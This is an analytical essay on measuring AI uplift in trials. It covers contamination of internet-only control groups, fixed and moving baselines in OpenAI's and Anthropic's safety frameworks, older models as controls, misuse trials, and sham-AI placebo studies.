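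A determined attacker might spend a year on a task that a trial volunteer gives up after a week. Trials may therefore understate the overall danger, but not necessarily how much AI adds to it, because persistence also helps people without AI. In the Los Alamos pilot, a second attempt cut the ratio from 3 to 1.3. Given enough time, AI might mainly affect how soon an attacker succeeds. Researchers could measure this by recording how long each success takes and running the trial long enough for a fair number of people in the internet-only group to succeed.

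## Keeping AI out of the control group, and dating the baseline

Giving a control group the internet without AI is now difficult because many search engines, including Google, show an AI-written summary above their links. Participants may read an LLM's answer without asking for one, and they can also open a chatbot in another tab. The description "internet only" is therefore clear only if the researchers also report what they blocked, how and when.

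AI summaries in search engines can affect a trial's results by themselves, as Google's AI Overview did in one of Melumad and Yun's learning experiments. If the control group in a chatbot trial reads them, the trial partly compares one LLM with another.

AI can also reach control participants through other people. Paskov and colleagues call this "spillover" and use "contamination" only for control participants' own use of AI. Spillover occurs, for example, when a student who never opens a chatbot copies a classmate's AI-written plan. Website filters can't prevent this. The risk is highest where people share what they know, as in classrooms, laboratories and offices.

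### Blocks, rules and amnesties

In their eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues relied mainly on technical barriers. They gave participants Chromebooks and smartphones for the study, and used firewalls on the devices and the network to block every LLM tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. They also blocked easily overlooked tools such as Reddit Answers, an LLM built into a forum site that participants could otherwise read. The two groups worked in separate rooms.

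These barriers worked only in the laboratory, where participants spent 20 hours a week. Elsewhere, the trial relied on rules that barred participants from studying the tasks at home and barred the control group from getting help from LLMs. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding these four participants changed none of the conclusions.

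Four is a minimum, because it counts only people who admitted breaking the rule. Control participants became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that an LLM would have helped them, so the temptation to break the rule probably grew.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a lighter approach, in which control participants had to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without the AI Overview. This is cheap and needs no special equipment, but it works only if people remember to use the tab. The study's platform logged every call to its own LLMs, so the logs would show whether a control participant had used those, but not whether one had opened ChatGPT in another window.

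The researchers acknowledge that gap but argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage and got no reward for good answers. The researchers also gave each set of questions a code name to make cheating harder. A few participants still found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

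Secret AI use in a control group brings the two groups' results closer together. Strict barriers therefore mattered more in the laboratory trial, which found no significant difference, than in the study of written problems, where such use would only mean that the LLM users' true advantage was larger than measured.

Neither approach removes AI-written text from ordinary websites. A control participant who avoids chatbots may still follow chatbot-written instructions on a blog.

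The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed several other measures. Researchers can schedule the groups at different times, or recruit people who are unlikely to know each other. They can monitor control participants and remove those who use AI. After the study, they can also offer an amnesty to participants who admit breaking the rules, and exclude their data.

Promising control participants that they won't be penalized for admitting they used AI should give a more accurate count than an ordinary survey, especially if they have already been paid. Researchers can use the count to estimate how much this contamination has shrunk the measured effect, but excluding the participants who admit it would make the two groups less comparable.

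Several interviewees preferred giving people reasons to comply over surveillance. This is hard to combine with realism. A bonus for good work makes participants try as hard as they would in a real job, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Longer and more natural trials also give the control group more opportunities to use AI or hear about its answers.

### How much contamination shrinks an effect

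Suppose that using AI adds the same number of points to everybody's score. Each group's average then rises by that number times the share of the group that uses AI. Subtracting one average from the other gives:

observed difference = (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group) × effect

If 90% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use AI, and its effect is 10 points, the observed difference is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. Of the missing 3 points, 1 is lost because some people in the AI group never used the AI, and 2 are lost because some people in the control group did.

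Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the number needed grows with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. Detecting a 7-point effect as reliably as a 10-point one takes (10/7)², or about 2.04, times as many people. The table shows how quickly the number needed rises if use in the AI group stays at 90%.

| Control group using AI | Observed difference | Participants needed, compared with perfect compliance |
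|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 7 points | 2.0 times |
| 40% | 5 points | 4.0 times |
| 60% | 3 points | 11.1 times |

In the laboratory trial, two of the 77 people in the LLM group left within 48 hours without opening an LLM. If the other 75 all count as users, the share using AI was about 97% in the LLM group and 5% in the control group, and a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 9.2. Even if four times as many control participants used AI as admitted it, the trial would still have shown about three quarters of the effect. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain why the trial found so little effect on its main outcome, and the very low success rates in both groups are a better explanation.

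Researchers who know both shares can reverse the formula, dividing 7 points by 0.7 to recover the original 10. Paskov and colleagues list adjustments for non-compliance among the repairs researchers can make after a trial, but this one depends on strong assumptions.

One assumption is that being assigned to a group affects people's scores only through their use of AI. Participants' expectations can violate this assumption. If 1 of the 7 points arose because control participants were discouraged, only 6 came from AI use, and the effect is 6/0.7, or about 8.6. Dividing all 7 points by 0.7 would give 10, because it would also scale up the point caused by discouragement.

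The corrected figure also applies to only some of the participants. In this example, about 20% of people would use AI whichever group they were in, and 10% wouldn't use it in either (assuming nobody does the opposite of what they are told). The trial can't measure AI's effect on them. The 10 points are the average effect for the remaining 70%, whose use of AI depended on their assignment. If the people most determined to use AI also benefit most from it, the average over everybody would be higher.

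The correction also depends on an accurate count of the control participants who used AI. If 40% did but researchers believe only 20% did, they will report an effect of 10 points when the true one is 14. Part-time use complicates the correction further, because someone who consults a chatbot in a quarter of sessions may get much more or much less than a quarter of the benefit.

The formula doesn't work for ratios. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, a ratio of 2. With the same shares of 90% and 20%, the observed success rates are 19% and 12%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 2.3, which is too high. Researchers have to correct the success rates first and then calculate the ratio.

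### Tools that change during a trial

Even if the control group never uses AI, the AI tools can change during a trial. Hong and colleagues started their trial in June 2025 and gave the LLM group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August. In the study of written problems, Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

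A model can also change while keeping the same name. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that this had happened with a model that began to refuse more requests, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches everyone at the same point in the trial, the comparison remains fair, but the result applies to a product that changed during the trial. If participants start on different dates, some get a different treatment from others.

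Control conditions change too. A list of blocked websites from June won't include a chatbot that launches in July, and a search engine can add an AI feature at any time. Interviewees suggested that AI developers should guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study. Keeping the web fixed would probably be harder, so researchers running long trials need to keep checking what their control group sees.

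### Moving and fixed baselines

After several years of these changes, researchers have to choose which year's tools a new model should have to beat. A moving baseline uses the tools people currently have, while a fixed baseline uses those available on a stated date. The invented figures below illustrate how much the results can differ between the two. They give the percentage of novices who succeed at a dangerous task, which was 10% with the tools of 2021.

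| Year | Success with tools already available | Success with the new model | Gain over current tools | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 2025 | 16% | 22% | 6 points | 12 points |
| 2026 | 22% | 28% | 6 points | 18 points |
| 2027 | 28% | 34% | 6 points | 24 points |

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that adds more than 10 points. With the 2021 baseline, every model from 2025 onwards needs them, but with a moving baseline no model ever does, even though the success rate more than triples.

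AI companies face this choice in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs based on its abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model needs strong safeguards before release if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in 2022, so this baseline excludes it and all later tools. For help with AI research, OpenAI compares a model with what its own researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI gives no baseline year in its thresholds for cyberattacks.

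The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Competitors' behaviour can therefore affect how OpenAI responds to a dangerous model, but the fixed baseline still determines whether a model counts as dangerous.

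OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses both an undated and a dated baseline. A model belongs in the lowest tier of weapons risk if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in the next tier if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. As search engines incorporate more AI, a single model could fit both descriptions.

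These dates may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was still using that framework on September 1 to assess its model Astra.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline date for one of its thresholds. That threshold covers models that would let a well-funded team develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A team without the new model therefore still has a chatbot, which it wouldn't have under OpenAI's 2021 baseline. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly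 help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and gives no date.

Anthropic's baseline for AI research is the fastest sustained rate of progress made without significant AI contributions, so it is defined by a condition instead of a year. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at double that rate, if automated research is a plausible cause. The baseline can't rise as AI does more of the research, because progress made with significant help from AI doesn't count towards it.

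### The case for each baseline

A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to use a moving baseline. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, holding back another one prevents little harm. Anthropic makes a related argument for changing its policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

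The problem is that every company can reason this way at once. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each release adds nothing compared with a world that already has the other model, but together they may add a great deal. A moving baseline counts that increase against neither company. It also favors the company that releases later. A model that would have crossed a threshold in January may fall below it in March because a competitor released a similar one in February.

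A fixed baseline captures the whole increase and lets people compare results from different years. But nobody can go back and run a trial in 2021. The closest substitute is a control group like that of Hong and colleagues, which used the 2025 web without LLMs. That web had four more years of videos, papers and forum answers, which probably made the control group more successful than it would have been in 2021 and made the measured gain smaller.

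The participants have changed too, which could push the measured gain in the other direction. People who are used to chatbots may be out of practice at searching without them, and some refuse to work without AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that two studies of the same people can be hard to compare even if they are only six months apart, because the participants become more familiar with LLMs.

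The same familiarity affects the AI group. Another interviewee distinguished between how well people use a model today and how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A trial before release measures only how well people use the model today, but the company that releases it has to deal with the effects of that later use. Limiting the control group to tools available in 2021 doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty is about future users of the new model.

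A fixed baseline also becomes less informative once models have passed it. In the table, every model from 2025 onwards exceeds the 10-point limit, even if it is no more dangerous than the model before it. The limit can still justify keeping safeguards, but it no longer helps a company decide which new releases need stronger ones.

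## Earlier and weaker models as the control

Researchers are finding it harder to recruit people who will work without AI, which is one reason to give the control group an older model instead of no AI. METR, the research organisation behind the trial by Becker and colleagues, started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced programmers (METR, 2026). As before, the programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. This time, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

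Other programmers declined to take part. Some who did take part were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

The missing tasks are mostly ones on which people expect AI to help a lot, so the trial probably understates the benefit. Suppose every task takes 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts half of the tasks to 9 hours and the other half to 4. AI then saves 35% of the total time. If programmers hold back half of the tasks that AI cuts to 4 hours, the measured saving is 27%.

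METR measured an 18% time saving among ten programmers from the first trial and 4% among the newcomers, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown since early 2025.

METR is now redesigning the study. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It may also assign AI use by programmer rather than by task. None of these options gives the control group an older model.

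Using an older model as the control might keep more tasks in the trial, because a programmer who dreads spending 20 hours on a task without AI may accept spending 4 hours on it with last year's assistant. But people who strongly prefer the newest model could still hold back tasks where they think it would make a difference. Their reluctance would also grow as the control model aged, so researchers would have to keep replacing it.

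### What both groups share

Researchers can give two groups different models behind the same chat window, with the same instructions and introduction. Both groups then type questions, wait for answers and check them, and both experience the novelty of using a chatbot. The comparison estimates the gain from the older model to the newer one, which was 6 points in the invented five-arm trial of report writing. A company whose staff already have the older model needs this estimate to decide whether to pay for an upgrade.

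The gain over an earlier or weaker model is usually smaller than the gain over no tool, so measuring it takes more participants. In that example, detecting a 6-point difference as reliably as the 22-point lead over no tool would take about 13 times as many.

The two groups' experiences can still differ. A participant who uses the new model every day at work may recognise the older one from its first answer and feel they were given the worse tool. Identical instructions may also favour one model if the researchers refined them using only that model.

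### A weaker assistant for forecasters

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) used a weaker model as the control in a forecasting trial. On 21 November 2023, participants predicted six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. All participants used a website that looked like ChatGPT and had to send their assistant at least one message. The analysis included 991 people.

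Two of the three groups had GPT-4-Turbo. For one group, its instructions drew on the habits of unusually accurate human forecasters. For the other, it was instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. The control group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to give any forecasts.

Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a weaker assistant rather than no tool because people with no website to visit might have rushed through the questions. With an assistant to use, everybody had a reason to spend time on them.

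Forecasting errors were 24% smaller with the well-instructed assistant than with the control, and 28% smaller with the overconfident assistant. The difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo groups was not statistically significant, although the well-instructed assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions.

A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, largely explains this odd result. Many people seem to have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. The overconfident assistant's users gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the well-instructed assistant and 29% smaller with the overconfident one. This pattern is more plausible, but Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question only after seeing the data.

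The control group had a weaker model than the other groups, and its assistant was barred from giving forecasts. The 24% gain therefore doesn't measure the progress from DaVinci-003 to GPT-4-Turbo. A fourth group using GPT-4-Turbo with the same ban would have shown how much of the gain came from the numerical advice. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their result combines the effects of the model's abilities and its numerical forecasts.

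When the Bitcoin question is excluded, users of the overconfident assistant made smaller individual errors on average than the control group, but the error of their group's median forecast was nearly twice as large (0.28 compared with 0.15 on the trial's scale). The assistant may have prevented wild guesses while pulling many people in the same wrong direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out.

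### Thirteen models in one trial

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no AI, and looked for a trend across the models as the amount of computation used to train them increased. The design resembles a drug trial with 13 doses, whereas a trial with two models can compare only those two.

For every tenfold increase in training computation, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI gained the most. Their time fell by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for the faster translators. The average benefit of an upgrade can therefore differ substantially from the benefit to a particular team.

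*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each additional year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in task time. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a reduction of about 6%, but not a statistically significant one (p = 0.31).

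Merali nevertheless uses the second estimate to divide the yearly gain, attributing 56% to more computation and 44% to better algorithms. With a p-value of 0.31, the data are compatible with computation contributing none of the gain or all of it.

The 8% figure mixes the gain from having any AI with the gain from having a newer model. This is because Merali dates each model by the number of months from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to its own, and enters the people without AI as month zero.

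A hypothetical example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI cuts a task from 25 minutes to 20 whichever model people use, so newer models add nothing. One group has no AI, and three groups of the same size have models released 12, 24 and 36 months after ChatGPT. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their times would still show times falling by about 6.5% a year. With 13 models, the control group would carry less weight and the false trend would be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear. Fitting the line to the 13 models alone would avoid the problem.

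Merali examined grades on analysis and writing tasks. People without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7, while people with AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of how much computation had gone into their model, so better models raised the quality of the work no more than weaker ones did. Without the no-AI group, the flat trend across models might have suggested that AI had no effect on quality.

The models themselves did improve when working alone, gaining about half a point with each tenfold increase in computation, and the best averaged more than 6. Merali suggests that people made the best models' answers worse, bringing them closer to their own level, or stopped when the work seemed good enough. Better training might help people who make good answers worse, while those who stop early may only need a stronger incentive to continue.

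Merali's participants used a plain, text-only chat window with few tools. This made the comparison cleaner but may have hidden some of the newer models' strengths. On analysis and writing tasks, completion time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, it fell by 4.8%, which was not statistically significant. A company that buys a new assistant also gets its new tools, so it needs to compare whole products. Identical chat windows are better for measuring what the model alone contributes.

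### One Claude model against another

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a misuse trial that included an internet-only group and a group using an older model. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours, over three days, to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and counted how many it contained. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself.

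| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |
| People with Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |

Comparison with the internet-only group gives an estimate of how much Mythos Preview helps beyond web access, but it can't show how much of that help people could already get from Opus 4.6. Comparing the two models addresses that question. The Mythos Preview group had an average of 2.3 fewer critical failures than the Opus 4.6 group.

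The evidence that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 is fairly weak. Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. The two model groups had ten and twelve people, so a few unusually able participants could account for much of the difference. The best protocol in each of these groups had two critical failures, and nobody in either group produced a complete one.

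The two groups' assistants may also have refused to help at different rates. Anthropic labels only Mythos Preview "helpful-only", meaning without safeguards. If Opus 4.6 kept its safeguards, part of the 2.3 comes from refusals rather than a difference in knowledge. A trial meant to measure progress in ability should remove the safeguards from both models or from neither.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports two trials that had no group using an older model, so they could not directly compare the new model with its predecessors. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists had the new model and three had only the internet. In the biology trial, all five teams had the new model. Some expert testers did judge Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview or other earlier models, but they knew which model they were testing, and some were relying on their memory of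 previous tests.

### Why results don't chain across trials

Comparing models across separate trials can be misleading. In the last row of the table, people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, but this doesn't show that the newer model is worse. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and although both groups were limited to 16 hours of work, an extra day leaves more time to rest and notice mistakes. The groups were also made up of different people, and with only ten in each, chance could produce a difference of one failure.

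Even the 5.6 is uncertain, since Anthropic gave the figure as 5.8 in the original system card for Opus 4.5. The change is small, but it suggests that scores from separate reports may be based on different marking.

One fix is to compare each model with the control group of its own trial, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5 and the earlier Opus 4. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the Opus 4 control group scored lower. The last two rows of the table below were calculated from the published scores and uplift ratios.

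| | Opus 4 trial (2 days) | Opus 4.5 trial (4 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the model | 49.8% | 66.8% |
| Uplift ratio | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Implied internet-only score | 27% | 34% |
| Gain over internet only | 22 points | 33 points |

Raw scores were 34% higher with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4. The uplift ratio was only 8% higher, while the gain in points was 47% larger. Comparing ratios correctly adjusts for the extra days if they multiply everyone's score by the same factor, and comparing gains in points does so if they add the same number of points to everyone's score. Both adjustments can be wrong if extra time helps people with AI more or less than people without it. A trial that compared Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 over the same number of days would need neither assumption.

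Merali's forecasts rely on chaining too. The 2024 paper starts with two productivity gains measured with older models, 14% in a study of call-centre workers and 40% in a study of writing tasks. In the translation trial, models of those sizes gave 54.9% and 72.8% of the largest model's benefit. Merali therefore divides 14% by 0.549 and 40% by 0.728, and concludes that the largest model would have raised productivity by 25.5% in the call centre and 54.9% in the writing tasks.

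This assumes that a small model provides the same share of a large model's benefit in every kind of work. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that. Training computation affected time about half as much as it did in translation, and it had no visible effect on the quality of analysis and writing.

The ten-year forecast in the 2025 paper also double-counts part of the jump from no AI to AI. Merali starts with an 81% gain in base earnings per minute over people without AI, then reduces task times by 8% a year, which produces a 175% gain after five years. The 8% trend already includes part of that jump, because the no-AI group is at month zero.

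### Models that change or disappear

Unannounced updates are a bigger problem in a trial of two models, because an update to only one changes the difference between them. If the older model starts refusing more requests halfway through the trial, the newer one will appear to have improved.

Safeguards can also replace the assigned model with another. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen requests for sensitive topics such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, a request that triggers a classifier in its own apps goes to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out. In a trial of Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 on biology questions, both groups could be reading answers from Opus 4.8, and the trial would show little difference between them.

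The apps also show users which model handled their request, which would reveal a participant's group. Since the replacement is always the newest Opus model, Fable 5's answers on these topics can change when Anthropic releases another one. Two days after the date of the system card, Anthropic updated the card to describe a change in the safeguard on advanced AI development. Despite this disclosure, a trial already under way would still have tested two different systems under one name.

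Recording only a model's name is therefore not enough. Paskov and colleagues recommend version identifiers that cover the whole system's configuration as well as the model. The configuration can include standing instructions, safety filters and connected tools, any of which can affect the results. Researchers could also put the same test questions to both models every week. A sudden change in the answers would at least alert them to an update, but small changes would be easy to miss because a model's wording varies from one answer to the next.

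When a company withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can use it as a control again. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described the related problem of reviewers asking why a study didn't test some other model. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on any available model, but to rerun a trial they need new participants. By the time they have recruited them, the company may have withdrawn the original control model, in which case they can't repeat even the whole trial.

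Paskov and colleagues propose that companies keep old versions available to researchers, through secure facilities if necessary. Models with downloadable weights are a simpler solution because researchers can store the files and run them years later. Such a model may be weaker than the one most people used at the time, so it is better for providing a stable reference point than for estimating the benefit of an upgrade.

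### Tasks that favour one of the models

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins. Suppose two equally good models can each do 50 out of 100 tasks, and 25 of those tasks are ones both can do. Researchers who want a challenging trial pick the 50 tasks the older model can't do. The newer model can do 25 of them, so it beats the older one by 50% to 0%. Picking the tasks the newer model can't do would reverse the result.

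This bias can also arise less obviously, when developers train new models on the kinds of work that are easiest to test. Trials also favour tasks with clear right answers, because graders can score them reliably, so the measured gain may be larger than the gain on messier work. This can happen even if the researchers have never seen either model's results. Drawing tasks at random from a record of people's actual work would reduce the bias, provided the researchers keep the tasks that are hard to grade.

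But people's work changes with the tools they have. Some programmers told METR that they attempted different tasks once they had AI agents, which can carry out many steps without supervision. A list of tasks from before the agents arrived would miss this new work, while a later list might include tasks that nobody would have tried with the older model. The two lists can give different estimates of the upgrade's value. Both estimates can be correct, because the first measures how much faster people can do their existing work and the second measures how much the upgrade helps with the work they have since taken on.

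### Losing the total effect

A trial that compares only two models can't show whether either is better than no AI. Schoenegger and colleagues concede that their assistants might have made people's forecasts worse. They think this is unlikely, partly because they expected DaVinci-003 to give little advantage over no assistant, but their trial had no unaided group to test this.

A tie between two models is also hard to interpret without a no-AI group. The flat grades in Merali's second trial would have been hard to interpret if the trial had not included one.

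METR wants to know how much AI speeds up programming because faster programming could speed up AI research. Comparisons between successive models wouldn't measure the total speedup, even if each were accurate, unless at least one model was also reliably compared with work without AI. METR expects programmers to become more reluctant to work without AI as models improve, so that comparison will get harder to make each year.

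## Sham AI systems as placebo controls

A comparison with a sham AI measures a tool's benefit over having no AI, which a comparison between two working models does not. It also avoids the difference in beliefs that arises when the control group knows it has no tool.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) distinguish two uses of shams. A placebo study compares a sham with nothing, to measure the effect of belief alone. A placebo-controlled study compares a working system with a sham, to measure what the system does beyond the effect of belief. They searched a large library of computing research for both kinds and found 27 relevant papers. Only four had used a sham as the control for a working system, so most of what researchers know about AI shams comes from placebo studies.

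### Running a sham study

A sham AI system needs a convincing cover story. Kosch and colleagues told participants that an AI would watch them through their webcams, judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. Participants could see the webcam picture on screen, but no AI was analysing it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) attached electrodes to participants' fingers and described an AI that would match the pace of a task to their stress. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, the researchers pretended to connect an ordinary office mouse to an AI model and staged a small setup error to make the connection look real.

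Next, participants usually take a short quiz on the story. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, 75 of the 349 people who finished got at least one of three questions wrong, and the researchers excluded them. The quiz shows whether people understood the story, but not whether they believed it or expected the AI to help, so researchers also ask how well participants expect to do.

A sham AI system has to appear active during the task without affecting it. This is easiest if the task already varies. Kosch and colleagues gave all participants the same word puzzles in random order. The words had three to eight letters, so an easy word after a mistake could look as if the AI had chosen it. Kloft and colleagues randomly varied the pause before each letter for a similar reason.

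After the trial, researchers check whether participants believed in the AI, and they reveal the deception. When Kloft and colleagues asked 64 people after the debriefing whether they had believed in the AI, 27 said yes, 27 said partly and 10 said no. In the mouse study, the researchers asked about deception before the debriefing, and none of the 28 participants had suspected any.

The timing of the question may explain part of that gap. People who have just learned of a deception may claim they partly suspected it, while people who haven't been told may never consider the possibility. It seems better to ask before the debriefing, but only after everything else is finished, because the question itself can arouse suspicion.

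Observant people are probably more likely to see through a sham AI, and they may also be better at the task. If so, excluding participants who doubted the sham from the sham group alone would leave a weaker control group and exaggerate the benefit of the real AI.

### Higher expectations, unchanged scores

Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people for their first experiment and analysed 255. Each person heard about three versions of the task and then learned which one they would get. One supposedly used the webcam AI, another supposedly made puzzles easier after mistakes, and the third had no adaptation. Only the error-based version significantly raised expectations. Participants solved 68% of the puzzles with the webcam AI and 71% with each of the other two versions. Neither sham differed significantly from no adaptation.

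Large differences between people could have hidden a small effect, so in the second experiment everyone tried both the webcam AI and no adaptation, with 40 puzzles in each condition. Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 new people and analysed data from 75. The sham AI raised the average number of puzzles participants expected to solve from 21.1 to 24.4, but they solved an average of 24.3 without it and 24.5 with it (60.8% and 61.2%).

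Kosch and colleagues report that the data favour no effect over an effect by 7.7 to 1, which is moderately strong evidence but does not rule out a small effect. Their published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the sham to 6 points better, or roughly two puzzles either way.

Participants who expected more help from the AI also improved more with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues regard this as partial support for a placebo effect on performance, but practice could produce the same pattern. Participants gave their second estimate after solving 40 puzzles. A participant who felt she was improving would expect a higher score in the second half and probably get one. If she had the AI in that half, both her expectations and her results would favour the AI, even if her belief in it had no effect.

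The effect on opinions was clearer, as participants still thought after finishing that they had done better with the AI. A trial that asks people how much a tool helped them is therefore much more likely to be affected by this problem than one that counts solved puzzles.

### A small gain in recognising letters

Kloft and colleagues reported that a sham AI system affected performance itself. A letter flashed for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters it had been. Each person did 200 trials with the sham supposedly active and 200 with it supposedly off. People averaged 604 milliseconds per answer and got 90.1% right when it was supposedly active, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when it was supposedly off.

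To explain the difference, Kloft and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence, starting midway between two boundaries, one for each answer. The person answers when the evidence reaches a boundary. The model has three main quantities:

- **Drift rate (v):** how quickly evidence for the correct answer builds up.
- **Boundary separation (α):** how far apart the boundaries are, and so how much evidence a person needs before answering.
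- **Non-decision time (τ):** the time spent on seeing the letter and pressing the key.

In the standard version of the model, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−vα)), where v is the drift rate and α is the distance between the boundaries. A higher drift rate makes answers faster and more accurate, while wider boundaries make them slower but more accurate. In percentage terms, the published estimates suggest that the sham raised the drift rate by about 6%, widened the boundaries by about 2% and cut the non-decision time by about 4%. People therefore seemed to take in information faster and to be slightly more careful.

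The evidence for this is weaker than the narrow error margins suggest. The analysis allowed for some people being faster than others, but it assumed that the sham affected everyone equally. It therefore overstated the strength of the evidence from more than 22,000 responses by only 58 people. The standardised difference in speed was 0.12, which gives a t-value of about 0.9 in a simple comparison of the 58 people's averages, far from significant. Practice made a larger difference, cutting the average time by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves.

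Kloft and colleagues had expected people who heard good things about the AI to become less cautious, but their decision boundaries widened instead.

Even if the effect is real, belief in AI help may not be the cause. When the sham was active, participants were told that the AI would monitor their behaviour and body signals, and they may have concentrated harder because they felt watched. This would fit the finding that the effect was no different among people who said they hadn't believed in the AI.

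### Bad descriptions that didn't lower expectations

Kloft and colleagues told about half of their participants that the AI was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance and increased their stress. These participants still expected to do better with it. The researchers tested nearly all of this group before switching to the group that heard a positive description. The comparison between the two groups therefore isn't properly randomised, but the finding that the negative group expected to improve doesn't depend on it.

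Inattentive reading explains some of this optimism. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, expectations averaged 4.6 in that group and 5.1 among the rest. When estimating how many answers they would get right, the people who had to pass the questions no longer expected the AI to help.

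Researchers therefore can't assume that a discouraging introduction will cancel out enthusiasm for AI. They need to measure expectations after the introduction.

### Risk-taking and an ordinary mouse

*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) used a sham device, a cap of electrodes that supposedly sharpened people's thinking with inaudible sounds. A computer showed participants a set of cards face up for a second, then shuffled them too fast to follow. Participants believed the device would help them keep track of the cards, which they then turned over one at a time, gaining a few points for most cards but losing 250 or 750 for a bad one.

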